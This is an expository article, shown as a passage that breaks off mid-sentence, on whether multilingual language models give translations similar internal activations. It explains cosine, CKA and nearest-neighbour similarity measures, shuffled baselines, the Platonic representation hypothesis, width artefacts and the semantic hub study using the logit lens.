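# Do language models represent translations of the same text in similar ways?

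## The question and how similarity between activations is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. The network represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Most current models handle many languages, so the same model can process both "The cat is asleep." and "Le chat est endormi.", which share no words but mean nearly the same thing. Researchers who study multilingual models want to know whether the activations for such sentences are also similar. The network's design doesn't determine the answer. A model could process English and French separately, or it could convert both into a common internal format and return to a particular language only when it produces words.

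Some of the current interest in this question comes from work on images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a shared representation of reality. To test this across images and text, they gave photographs to vision models and the photographs' captions to language models, then compared the two sets of activations. Translation is a simpler case because both descriptions of the same thing are text and can go through the same model. Sentences paired with their translations, known as parallel text, take the place of the captioned photographs.

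"Are the activations similar?" is too vague a question to answer. Similarity can appear or disappear from one stage of the network to the next. It also depends on the measure, and the same activations can score 0 on one measure and a perfect 1 on another. Activations can also be similar without the model using that similarity.

### From a sentence to a table of numbers

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer might split the English sentence into five tokens (four words and the full stop) and the French one into seven, because its vocabulary has no single entry for "endormi" and the word is split into "end", "orm" and "i". The split varies between models, but a sentence and its translation usually have different numbers of tokens.

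The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long. For what happens next, the usual description follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network reads that vector and adds something to it:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

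Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ entering layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and in the usual text-generating models only from earlier ones. The term $m$ comes from a small network (the MLP) that processes each token separately after $a$ has been added. After the last layer, an output step turns the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the entries with high scores are the candidates for the next token.

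An activation, or hidden state, is this running vector for one token at one layer. At layer 10, the English sentence is a table of five rows, one per token, and the French sentence is a table of seven, with the same few thousand columns. The two tables can be compared at every layer, which gives 33 comparisons in a 32-layer model, counting the starting vectors. Each layer adds to the stream without erasing it, so a trace of the original word can remain alongside what later layers have computed about its meaning. Two activations can therefore agree in one component and differ in another, and any single similarity score will blend the two.

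### One vector per sentence

The five rows and seven rows do not line up. The second rows correspond here ("cat" and "chat"), but "asleep" corresponds to three rows, and in languages with different word orders even simple matches like "cat" and "chat" would be in different positions. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026), a study of which layers control a model's output language, notes that token-by-token comparison is very sensitive to such mismatches and needs an alignment step that often adds noise. Most researchers avoid the problem by pooling, which turns all of a sentence's rows into one vector.

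Tamo and colleagues take the average. For a sentence of $T$ tokens,

$$\bar h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

An average includes every token's vector, even the full stop's. "Endormi" contributes three of the seven vectors because the tokenizer split it into three pieces. In models that add no position information before the first layer, the average at that point ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same average. Attention partly corrects this in later layers by making each token's vector depend on the tokens before it. Tamo and colleagues accept that averaging hides differences between individual tokens and regard the average as a measure of overall meaning.

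The main alternative is to use only the last token's vector. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for an opening "The" is the same whatever follows it, and only the last token can draw on the entire sentence. The model also predicts the next token from this vector, so it holds a good deal of information about what is coming as well as about what has been said. If every sentence in both languages ends in a full stop, all the last tokens have the same starting vector, so every pair matches perfectly at the bottom of the network, whatever the sentences mean.

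Whether similarity is measured on the last token or on an average over tokens can determine whether any is found. Huh and colleagues averaged over caption tokens in their image comparison because the last token alone gave no strong signal. When they put each caption inside a prompt that broke off at "This is an image of a", the last token gave results similar to the average, with slightly lower scores. Plausibly, the prompt made the model gather the caption's content at the last token because it was about to name what the image showed. So a low last-token score doesn't necessarily mean that the sentence's content is absent, since it may reflect what the model was about to write.

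### Near the same point, or the same shape

With one vector per sentence, each sentence is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. "Similar" could then mean that a sentence and its translation lie near each other, which is positional similarity. It could also mean structural similarity, where the English and French points form the same pattern, with the same sentences close together and the same ones far apart, even if the two patterns are in different places or at different angles.

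A two-dimensional example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model placed four English sentences at the points in the table, and placed each French translation at its English sentence's point rotated 90 degrees around the origin.

| Sentence | English point | French point | Cosine of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep. | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | 0 |
| The dog is asleep. | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) | 0 |
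| The train is late. | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) | 0 |
| The bus is late. | (2, 4) | (−4, 2) | 0 |

Cosine similarity, the usual positional score, depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposed:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Every translation pair in the table is at a right angle, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. The English sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the French cat sentence is "The train is late.", at 0.88, so using cosine similarity to look up translations would give the wrong sentence.

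Yet the distances between the French points are exactly the same as those between the English points. Cat and dog are 1 apart in both languages, cat and train are about 4.24 apart in both, and the other four distances also match. The two sets of points therefore represent the same relationships between sentences.

Cosine can also be high between sentences with different meanings. If we add 100 to every coordinate of all eight points, the distances within each language stay the same, but all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The English cat sentence then has a cosine of 0.999 with both its translation and the French *train* sentence. Real transformers can have a similar problem because a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest and can dominate a dot product. For this reason, Huh and colleagues cut off the values above the 95th percentile before making any comparisons.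 A cosine of 0.9 between translations is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between sentences that are not translations.

### Formulas for structure

The two structural scores that recur in this literature both start from comparisons within one language. The older one here is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Put the English vectors into a table $X$ with one row per sentence, put the French vectors into $Y$ in the same order, and subtract from each table its own average row. Linear CKA is then

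$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means: square every entry, add them up, take the root. The formula looks like a comparison of coordinates, but Kornblith and colleagues use an identity that shows it to be something else. The numerator equals what one gets by writing out the dot product of every English sentence with every other English sentence, doing the same for the French, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry. CKA is high when pairs of sentences that go together in English also go together in French. For the eight points above, the numerator comes to 169.25 and so does the denominator, which gives a score of 1.

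The other score is mutual nearest neighbours. For each sentence $i$, find the $k$ sentences closest to it among the English points, $N_X(i)$, and the $k$ closest among the French points, $N_Y(i)$, and take the share that appears in both, averaged over all $n$ sentences:

$$\mathrm{mNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

In the example the cat sentence has the dog sentence as its nearest neighbour in both languages, train goes with bus, and the score is 1 for $k=1$. It is 1 for $k=2$ as well. For $k=3$ it would be 1 whatever the points looked like, since each sentence has only three others to choose from. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, make the same point about real evaluations: the score climbs to 1 trivially as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set. (A relative of this score, information imbalance, works in one direction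 at a time, from neighbours in one language to neighbours in the other.)

The scores differ in which kinds of change do not affect them. Suppose someone changes the French points but not the English ones.

| Change to the French points | Cosine of pairs | Linear CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every vector twice as long | same | same | same |
| Rotate or reflect the whole set | changes | same | same |
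| Shift every point by the same amount | changes | same | same |
| Stretch the set in one direction | changes | changes | changes only if neighbours change |

These entries hold in general, but for some arrangements of vectors, a result listed as changing can stay the same. The shift entry for neighbours also assumes straight-line distance. Many researchers, including Huh and colleagues, first scale every vector to length 1. In that case a shift does affect the neighbours, because it changes the angles between vectors.

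Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score comparing networks should ignore rotation, because the order in which a network numbers its neurons is arbitrary and renumbering them is a special case of rotation or reflection. The argument is weaker for two languages inside one model, because both use the same coordinates and the same later layers process both. A 90-degree rotation between English and French is then a real difference in how the model represents them, so scores that ignore rotation and scores that are sensitive to it are both informative. Between two separately trained models, only structure can be compared unless one first fits a map from one space to the other, such as a Procrustes rotation. CKA needs the same sentences on both sides, but the vectors may differ in width, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological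 and Artificial Neural Networks*.

A similarity score that also ignores stretching, and every other invertible linear map, fails for small samples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score is essentially the same for any two sets of activations once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. It would therefore be useless with a few hundred sentences and a few thousand coordinates, which is a common ratio in work on translations.

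CKA is also stricter than neighbour overlap. If the French points are stretched threefold along the narrow direction of their cloud, each sentence keeps the same nearest and second-nearest neighbours, so mutual nearest neighbours stays at 1, while CKA falls to 0.96. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, make the general point that a change that distorts all the distances but preserves their order leaves every neighbour set intact and can still lower CKA. Neighbour overlap also ignores the order within each set, so neighbours a, b, c count the same as c, a, b. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) develops a graded measure between the two, in which a shared neighbour counts for less the more its distances in the two representations differ.

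The choice between CKA and neighbour overlap depends on what one thinks a representation has to get right. Huh and colleagues chose neighbours partly because CKA counts every pair, and they doubted that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, is critical. That seems fair for photographs of all kinds of things, but less obviously so for translations, where it may matter whether the broad layout of topics carries over. The meaning of neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the collection. The ten nearest neighbours among a thousand sentences may be sentences on the same topic, while the ten nearest among a million may be near-paraphrases. Agreement on near-paraphrases is a finer test, as Shi and colleagues stress.

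### Scrambling the pairs

None of these scores has a fixed value that indicates no similarity. A shuffled control provides a baseline by keeping the English vectors in order, randomly reordering the French ones so that each English sentence is paired with another sentence's translation, and recomputing the score. Any similarity that remains cannot come from the correct pairing.

The toy example shows why this is needed even for a perfect score, since four sentences are too few to rule out getting one by chance. There are 24 ways to order the four French sentences. Mutual nearest neighbours at $k=1$ equals 1 in 8 of them and 0 in the other 16, for an average of one third. CKA averages 0.36 over the same 24 orders. One of the wrong orders, which swaps cat with train and dog with bus, gets a CKA of exactly 1, because the pattern is symmetrical and a structural score distinguishes sentences only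 by that pattern.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the chance level of neighbour overlap for unrelated data as $k/(n-1)$. This formula produces the one third above. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the setting Huh and colleagues used for images and captions, it produces just under 1 percent, so a score of 0.1 there would be about ten times chance. CKA has no such simple baseline. Its chance level can rise with the width of the vectors, which matters a good deal for the image experiments.

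Gröger and colleagues turn the control into a corrected score. They shuffle many times (200 in their synthetic tests), pool the shuffled scores with the real one, and find the value $\tau$ that cuts off the top 5 percent. For a score with a maximum of 1, the corrected version is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so a perfect match remains 1 and anything that chance could easily produce becomes 0. If a researcher has searched through all the layers and reported the best one, the shuffled runs have to include the same search. Otherwise a lucky maximum competes against ordinary chance.

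The control for cosine similarity is the average over mismatched pairs, which are texts that aren't translations of each other. In the example where all vectors pointed the same way, this average would also have been 0.999, so translations would have scored no higher than mismatched pairs.

Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffling assumes interchangeable samples. Sentences from a few articles or chapters are not interchangeable, so one would have to shuffle within each article or chapter. A sentence and its translation also share more than meaning. A long sentence usually has a long translation, and numerals such as "1789" and many proper names, such as "Robespierre", stay the same. Shuffling breaks these links along with the link in meaning. A score well above the control therefore shows that the correct pairing matters, but not how much of the score comes from shared meaning rather than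 from length, numerals and names.

### Testing for use

Even if a similarity survives all of this, it might not affect the model's output. The later layers might respond only to directions in which the two languages differ, in which case the similarity would be measurable but irrelevant to the output. Testing this requires intervening on the model. The standard method is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes.

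Suppose we run a model on the French prompt "La capitale du Royaume-Uni est" and save the last token's activation at, say, layer 15. We then run the model on the English prompt "The capital of Italy is", replace the last token's activation at layer 15 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run normally. If the model now answers "London", the later layers have used the content of the French prompt and expressed it in English, which is strong evidence that this content was in a form both languages can use. If it answers "Londres", the language was transferred along with the content. The choice of layer matters because "Londres" is almost guaranteed very late in the network, where the activation holds little except the next word. If the answer is still "Rome", the result is ambiguous, because the later layers can get "Italy" again from the earlier tokens, whose activations we didn't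 change.

The rotated points show why a patching test gives information that a structural score doesn't. CKA is 1 for these points, but patching the activation from the French cat sentence into an English run would give the later layers a vector whose closest English neighbour is the sentence about the train. Unless those layers had separate mechanisms for French, they would probably process the vector as if it came from the train sentence.

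Huh and colleagues describe a related test for pairs of models, called model stitching. A small connecting layer joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, and the test is whether the combined network still does its task. The connecting layer is trained, so it can learn to rotate everything back by 90 degrees. Stitching could therefore succeed on the rotated points where a plain patch would fail, and success shows only that the two representations are compatible up to whatever the connecting layer has learned to do.

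## Unrelated image models shown the same photographs

Much of the early evidence that separately trained networks can arrive at similar activations came from networks that process images. In the simplest case, one design is trained twice on the same photographs. Each run starts from different random weights, so the two trained networks also have different weights. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten such networks, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the layer of another network with the most similar activations. If the two networks had learned similar things and the similarity measure could detect it, the fourth layer of one should match the fourth layer of the other.

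With CKA, the corresponding layer scored highest 99.3 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Measures based on canonical correlation, most of which ignore stretching as well as rotation, identified the corresponding layer at most 15.1 percent of the time. Kornblith and colleagues treated this as a test of the measures, since they assumed that corresponding layers should be the most similar. But it is also evidence about the networks, because no measure could match the layers of two training runs that had nothing in common.

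Kornblith and colleagues also found corresponding layers in networks of different designs. When they compared shallow networks with deeper ones, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fall between the layers of the shallow one. The classification task made more of a difference than the design. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

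They also compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights were still random, and found much lower similarity. Both networks receive the same pixels, so some similarity can arise without training. Two photographs of the sea, for example, already resemble each other as pixels, and even random layers can preserve some of that resemblance. The much lower similarity with untrained networks suggests that most of the similarity between trained networks came from training.

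### Seventy-eight image models

Huh and colleagues made a much broader comparison, of 78 image models. They showed all the models the same 1,000 photographs of places and computed mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$ for pairs of models. Seventeen of the models were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches much as a language model processes tokens. Some of these had learned by classifying photographs, some by filling in hidden patches, and some by matching images to captions. The other 61 models were convolutional networks, an older design, and 49 of those were copies of one small network (ResNet-18), each trained on a different image collection. Many of these collections were synthetic.

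Huh and colleagues ranked the 78 models by how many of 19 classification tasks each solved. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 percent of the best score any model achieved on it. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. The weak models differed from the strong ones and also from each other.

This supports the idea that good image models resemble each other, but it doesn't show that ability causes the resemblance. Training a network on synthetic patterns will probably make it weak at recognizing photographs and also make its activations unusual. The strongest models may also have had more in common with each other than the weak ones did, since the large models in the collection were all vision transformers.

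The result also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which they report gave only "a very weak trend" even between models trained on the same kind of data, and then switched to neighbour overlap. When they later ranked pairs of image models by a range of measures, most of the rankings agreed closely. The choice of measure therefore affects how clearly similarity rises with ability more than it affects which pairs are most alike.

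Some of the evidence they review doesn't depend on a similarity score. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) used stitching to join a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, which fits the CIFAR results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also successfully joined networks trained with labels to networks trained without them.

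### What the hypothesis claims

Huh and colleagues based the Platonic representation hypothesis on these findings and their comparison of images with captions. They argue that photographs and sentences both record the same underlying events, so a model that learns to predict either well has to learn the statistics of those events. Good models of both kinds should therefore end up with the same representation. They suggest three reasons for this: few representations work for many tasks at once, large networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

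They also give a mathematical version for an idealized world. Suppose that a model learns to distinguish things that occur close together in time from things picked at random. In the best solution, the dot product of two representations is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The fraction says how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Now suppose that every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, with nothing lost in either. Two photographs then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. The fractions are the same, so the dot products are the same up to a constant, and a model of photographs and a model of sentences have the same geometry.

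Real photographs and sentences leave out a lot of information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They expect the amount of information two models' inputs share to limit how similar the models can be. They tested this by giving language models captions of different lengths for the same images, and longer, more detailed captions produced activations more similar to those of the image models.

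The similarity between images and captions was modest, with a highest neighbour overlap of 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. But the overlap rose steadily with the ability of the language model, which is the main evidence for convergence across kinds of data.

### Why wide models look similar by chance

Gröger and colleagues argue that part of this evidence is an artefact of model size. Better models tend to be wider, meaning their activations contain more numbers, and CKA rises with width even when two models have nothing in common.

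Suppose that two models produce pure noise, each assigning $d$ random numbers to each of $n$ items, all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares the two models' lists of dot products, which include each item's dot product with itself. That product is about $d$ in both models, however the items in one are matched with the items in the other. The dot product of two different items is positive as often as negative, and its square averages $d$.

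In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ self-products contribute about $n \cdot d \cdot d$, and the rest averages out to zero. In the denominator, where each list is compared with itself, the self-products contribute $nd^2$ again, and the roughly $n^2$ other products contribute another $n^2d$. So the score for two unrelated models is about

$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,001 items, this is 0.80. For mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$, the chance level is only 0.01, whatever the width.

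A more careful derivation also gives $d/(n+d)$. Gröger and colleagues prove that the numerator of CKA, in their scaling, averages $d^2/(n-1)$. They do not work out the denominator in full, but for Gaussian noise it averages $d(n+d)/(n-1)$, and dividing the first average by the second gives $d/(n+d)$. The average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is small at these sizes. They say only that CKA's chance level grows like $d/n$, which holds when there are many more items than dimensions. It can't hold for 4,096 dimensions and 1,001 items, because $d/n$ is then above 4 and CKA cannot exceed 1. In one of their simulations with unrelated noise, the raw CKA score approached 0.8.

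| Items | Width of both models | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4,096 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 1,001 | 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 1,001 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10,001 | 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

The chance level is usually lower for real activations than for pure noise. In the noise example, all 4,096 directions vary equally. If the activations vary equally in only 50 directions and hardly at all in the rest, 50 replaces 4,096 in the formula, and the chance level for 1,001 items falls to about 0.05. Subtracting 0.80 from published CKA scores would therefore be wrong. The chance level has to be measured on the activations themselves, by shuffling.

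Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that reasoning about random numbers explains how real models behave, because real activations are highly structured. They suggest that wider models may really be more similar because they have room to keep different attributes apart. This is a fair objection to explaining the effect with the noise formula, but it applies less to the shuffled control, which uses each model's real activations. Gröger and colleagues also checked real image models. Within two families of vision transformers, all shown the same 1,024 images, the score that shuffled pairs could reach rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88).

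Width can also inflate a real similarity. Gröger and colleagues construct an example in which two models share part of their signal and have a true CKA of, say, 0.25. If the models get wider while the number of items stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1.

This casts some doubt on Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider networks were more similar to each other, with CKA approaching 1, because some of that rise could be due to width alone. Their layer matching is harder to explain by width. Width inflation raises scores most for the widest candidate layer, whichever layer is being matched, so it would tend to select the same layer every time. Instead, the matches followed the order of the layers.

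### Searching for the best pair of layers

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of an image model with every layer of a language model and reported the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is 768 comparisons. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average even if the models had no real similarity. The actual effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but a high score by chance is still more likely for models with more layers.

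Gröger and colleagues simulated this with unrelated noise and found that the highest CKA score was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest corrected score didn't fix the problem, but applying the same search for the highest score to the shuffled runs did.

Searching for the highest score makes little difference to neighbour overlap. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the items vary independently. Taking the highest of several hundred scores would then raise the chance level from about 0.01 to roughly 0.013. The best image–caption score, 0.16, is about twelve times that, so neither width nor searching can account for it.

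### What remained after the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption experiment with 12 language models and 17 image models (204 pairs), and corrected every score for width and for the search. They then calculated how strongly each kind of score still rose with the language model's ability. The table shows this as a correlation, where 1 means a perfectly steady rise and 0 means no rise.

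| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (leaves out each item's product with itself) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The measures that use all the distances or dot products lose most of their trend, but neighbour overlap keeps nearly all of it. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that as models improve, they come to place the same items near each other. They found the same contrast between the measures when comparing video models with language models.

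All 204 pairs of image and language models still had more global similarity than shuffled pairs, so their overall layouts do have something in common. The correction removes most of the evidence that this similarity grows as models improve. For linear CKA, however, the correlation is still 0.45, so it seems more accurate to say that the trend weakened than that it vanished.

The result counts against the mathematical version of the Platonic hypothesis. In Huh and colleagues' idealized setting, models converge on the same dot products, which would give a CKA of 1. Agreement on neighbours is a much weaker form of convergence.

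Gröger and colleagues further conclude that models do not agree on how far away the neighbours are. Their test uses a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off quickly with distance, so that only very close items count. At the sharpest setting, raw scores were near 1, and most pairs of models did no better than when the items were shuffled. This test seems weak and could miss a real agreement about distances. For vectors of length 1, two items at a distance of 0.5 would have a similarity of about 0.000004 at that setting. If nearly every item is similar only to itself, the two models' tables of similarities are almost identical whatever the models have learned, and shuffling the items changes almost nothing.

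A better test comes from You and colleagues. Their graded version of neighbour overlap puts the two models' distances on a common scale, then gives less weight to shared neighbours whose distances differ. At one setting, a shared neighbour whose distances differ by 10 percent counts for 0.39 instead of 1. The average score at that setting was 39 percent of the unweighted score, and at a setting ten times stricter it was about 6 percent. This is roughly what we would expect if the distances to shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20 percent, so the models agree on distances approximately but not closely. More importantly, the rise in score with model ability flattened as the requirement became stricter.

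They disagree with Gröger and colleagues about whether the agreement is only local. To test this, they link all the items in each model into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and count how many links the two trees share. The share of common links rises with model ability even after the same correction. Although the tree spans the whole collection, the measure is still partly local, because the tree always includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. As this would suggest, the tree score and neighbour overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The result shows that models can agree about which items belong together without agreeing on distances, but it is weaker evidence that their large-scale layouts converge.

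Bangachev and colleagues suggest why two models might give a photograph the same neighbours but different distances to them. They suppose that an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions, one for each attribute of the item. The activation for a photograph of a black dog on grass might be a sum of directions for "dog", "black" and "grass". Two models can represent the same attributes but weight them differently, perhaps because one learned to name objects and the other to fill in missing patches. Photographs that share many attributes are then close together in both models, but their exact distances differ. To support this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few components. The components were often more similar across models than the original activations were.

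All of these corrected results compare images or videos with text. Nobody has applied the same correction to the finding about the 78 image models, though that finding is based on neighbour overlap, the measure whose scores the correction hardly changes.

### One photograph in two models, one meaning in one model

The comparison with translations is loose, because the image studies give two models the same input, while the translation question is about one model given two different inputs. A high similarity score would therefore mean something different for translations, and would be more impressive in some ways and less in others.

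Both image models receive identical pixels, so any resemblance between two photographs is available to both. Photographs resemble each other to different degrees, and a wide layer of random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. Two untrained networks could therefore agree about photographs to some extent just by preserving those resemblances. Gröger and colleagues found no similarity beyond chance between two unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise. A sentence and its translation provide much less resemblance to preserve. Apart from names, numerals and punctuation, an English sentence such as "The cat is asleep." and its Chinese translation have almost no text in common, so a model that represents them similarly must have learned to do so.

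Translations are also close to the ideal case in Huh and colleagues' argument. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, while a good translation leaves out very little of the original text. If the amount of shared information limits similarity, translations should score well above the 0.16 that images and captions reached.

On the other hand, a single model has an advantage over two separate ones because it processes both languages with the same weights, learned in one training run. Its training text may well have included translations, or pages that mix languages, from which it could learn the correspondence directly. Similar representations of English and French in such a model would therefore be weak evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which is about separately trained models converging. Two models, one trained only on English and the other only on French, would be a closer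 parallel.

The methods also need some adjustment. With a single model, researchers can report the score at every layer instead of searching for the best pair of layers, and they can also measure positional similarity. The width problem remains, and can be worse than in the image studies because collections of parallel text are often small. For 300 sentence pairs and a model 4,096 numbers wide, the noise formula gives a CKA of 0.93 for unrelated sentences.

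## English and Chinese sentences in Llama, Baichuan and BLOOM

The simplest way to find out whether a model gives translations similar activations is to run both versions of a sentence through it and compare the activations at every layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this with English and Chinese in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. The title comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain, the hub, combines signals from separate regions for sight, sound and so on. Wu and colleagues propose that language models work in a similar way, with early layers converting any kind of input into a common format, middle layers working in that format, and late layers turning the result back into a particular language.

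The study used four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Meta trained Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024) mostly on English text. Baichuan-2 (2023) was trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM (2022) on a fairly balanced mix of languages. All four are old and small compared with the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently in detail.

### Translations against mismatched pairs

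Wu and colleagues tested the models on 5,260 sentences of news text with professional translations. They added "This represents" after each English sentence and the equivalent words after each Chinese one, then took the last token's activation at each layer. They added these words because the models tend to switch to their main language after a complete sentence but are less likely to in the middle of one.

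For each layer they computed the average cosine similarity between translations and subtracted the average for sentences that don't match. With $e_i$ for the English vectors and $z_i$ for the Chinese ones, the score is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{avg}_{i}\,\cos(e_i, z_i)\;-\;\operatorname{avg}_{i\neq j}\,\cos(e_i, z_j)$$

The raw cosine similarity was high. After the subtraction, translations were still more similar than mismatched pairs, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. BLOOM showed the same trend.

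The added words partly determine the shape of this curve. As with sentences that all end in a full stop, the last token starts out identical for every sentence in a language, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero before the first layer. This is a strength of the design, because any difference at later layers must come from the sentence itself, through attention. But it also means that the score could only rise from its starting value. The fall after the middle layers is more informative because the set-up doesn't require it.

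To see why the subtraction matters, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part common to all sentences, with squared length $A$, and a part specific to the sentence, with squared length $B$. Suppose also that the specific parts of a sentence and its translation have a cosine of $r$, and that everything else is at right angles. Then

$$\cos(\text{translations}) = \frac{A+rB}{A+B}, \qquad \cos(\text{mismatched}) = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

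If $A$ is nine times $B$, even unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting this baseline leaves $rB/(A+B)$, which is zero if translations have nothing specific in common. Wu and colleagues calculated the baseline separately for each layer, which is necessary because the cosine between unrelated sentences can also rise in the middle layers.

The difference still depends on how large the common part is, as two imaginary layers show.

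| | Translations | Mismatched pairs | Difference | Agreement of the specific parts ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A=9$, $B=1$ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| $A=1$, $B=1$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second layer gets the higher score although translations agree less there. Dividing the difference by one minus the mismatched cosine would recover $r$ in this example. The correction by Gröger and colleagues is similar, dividing a score's excess over chance by the gap between chance and the maximum score. Wu and colleagues report the difference without dividing it, so their peak in the middle layers could mean that translations agree most there, or that unrelated sentences differ most there.

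Translations could also score higher than mismatched pairs because they share a topic, length or set of figures, even if the model doesn't represent who did what to whom. Wu and colleagues tested for this in a different experiment, which paired English sentences with logical formulas instead of translations. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake." they compared the correct formula with one that had the same words but the two names swapped. Across 2,233 such sentences, the activations were closer to the correct formula, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. They didn't run the equivalent test for translations, which would compare "The dog bit the man" with the Chinese for "The man bit the dog". BLOOM might do poorly on that test, given its result with the formulas.

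### The logit lens

A high $\Delta$ does not reveal what format the middle layers use. To look into this, Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To score the vocabulary, a model's output step multiplies the final vector $h$ by a table $O$ with one row for each entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a middle layer:

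$$p_{\text{lens}}(\cdot \mid h^{(\ell)}) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(O\,h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The result is a list of the words the model would rank highest if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This list can be meaningful because every layer adds to the same running vector, so a middle-layer vector is already in the coordinates that the output step uses.

A natural next word after the Chinese 这篇论文太难 ("This paper is so hard to") is 写 ("write"). At each layer, the lens gives a probability for 写 and a probability for "write", and we can see which is higher. Wu and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3 for 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. They kept only places where the next token was a whole Chinese word with an entry in a Chinese–English dictionary, and used the first token of the English translation.

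In the early layers, neither word was more probable than a word picked at random. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English word was clearly more probable than the Chinese one, although the text was Chinese and the model was about to produce Chinese. Llama-3 has 32 layers at this size, so the Chinese word became more probable than the English one only at the very end.

They then checked whole languages instead of single word pairs, using 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. For each vocabulary entry $w$ they estimated how likely it was to belong to each language, from how often it occurred in web text in that language. They then weighted these estimates by the lens probabilities:

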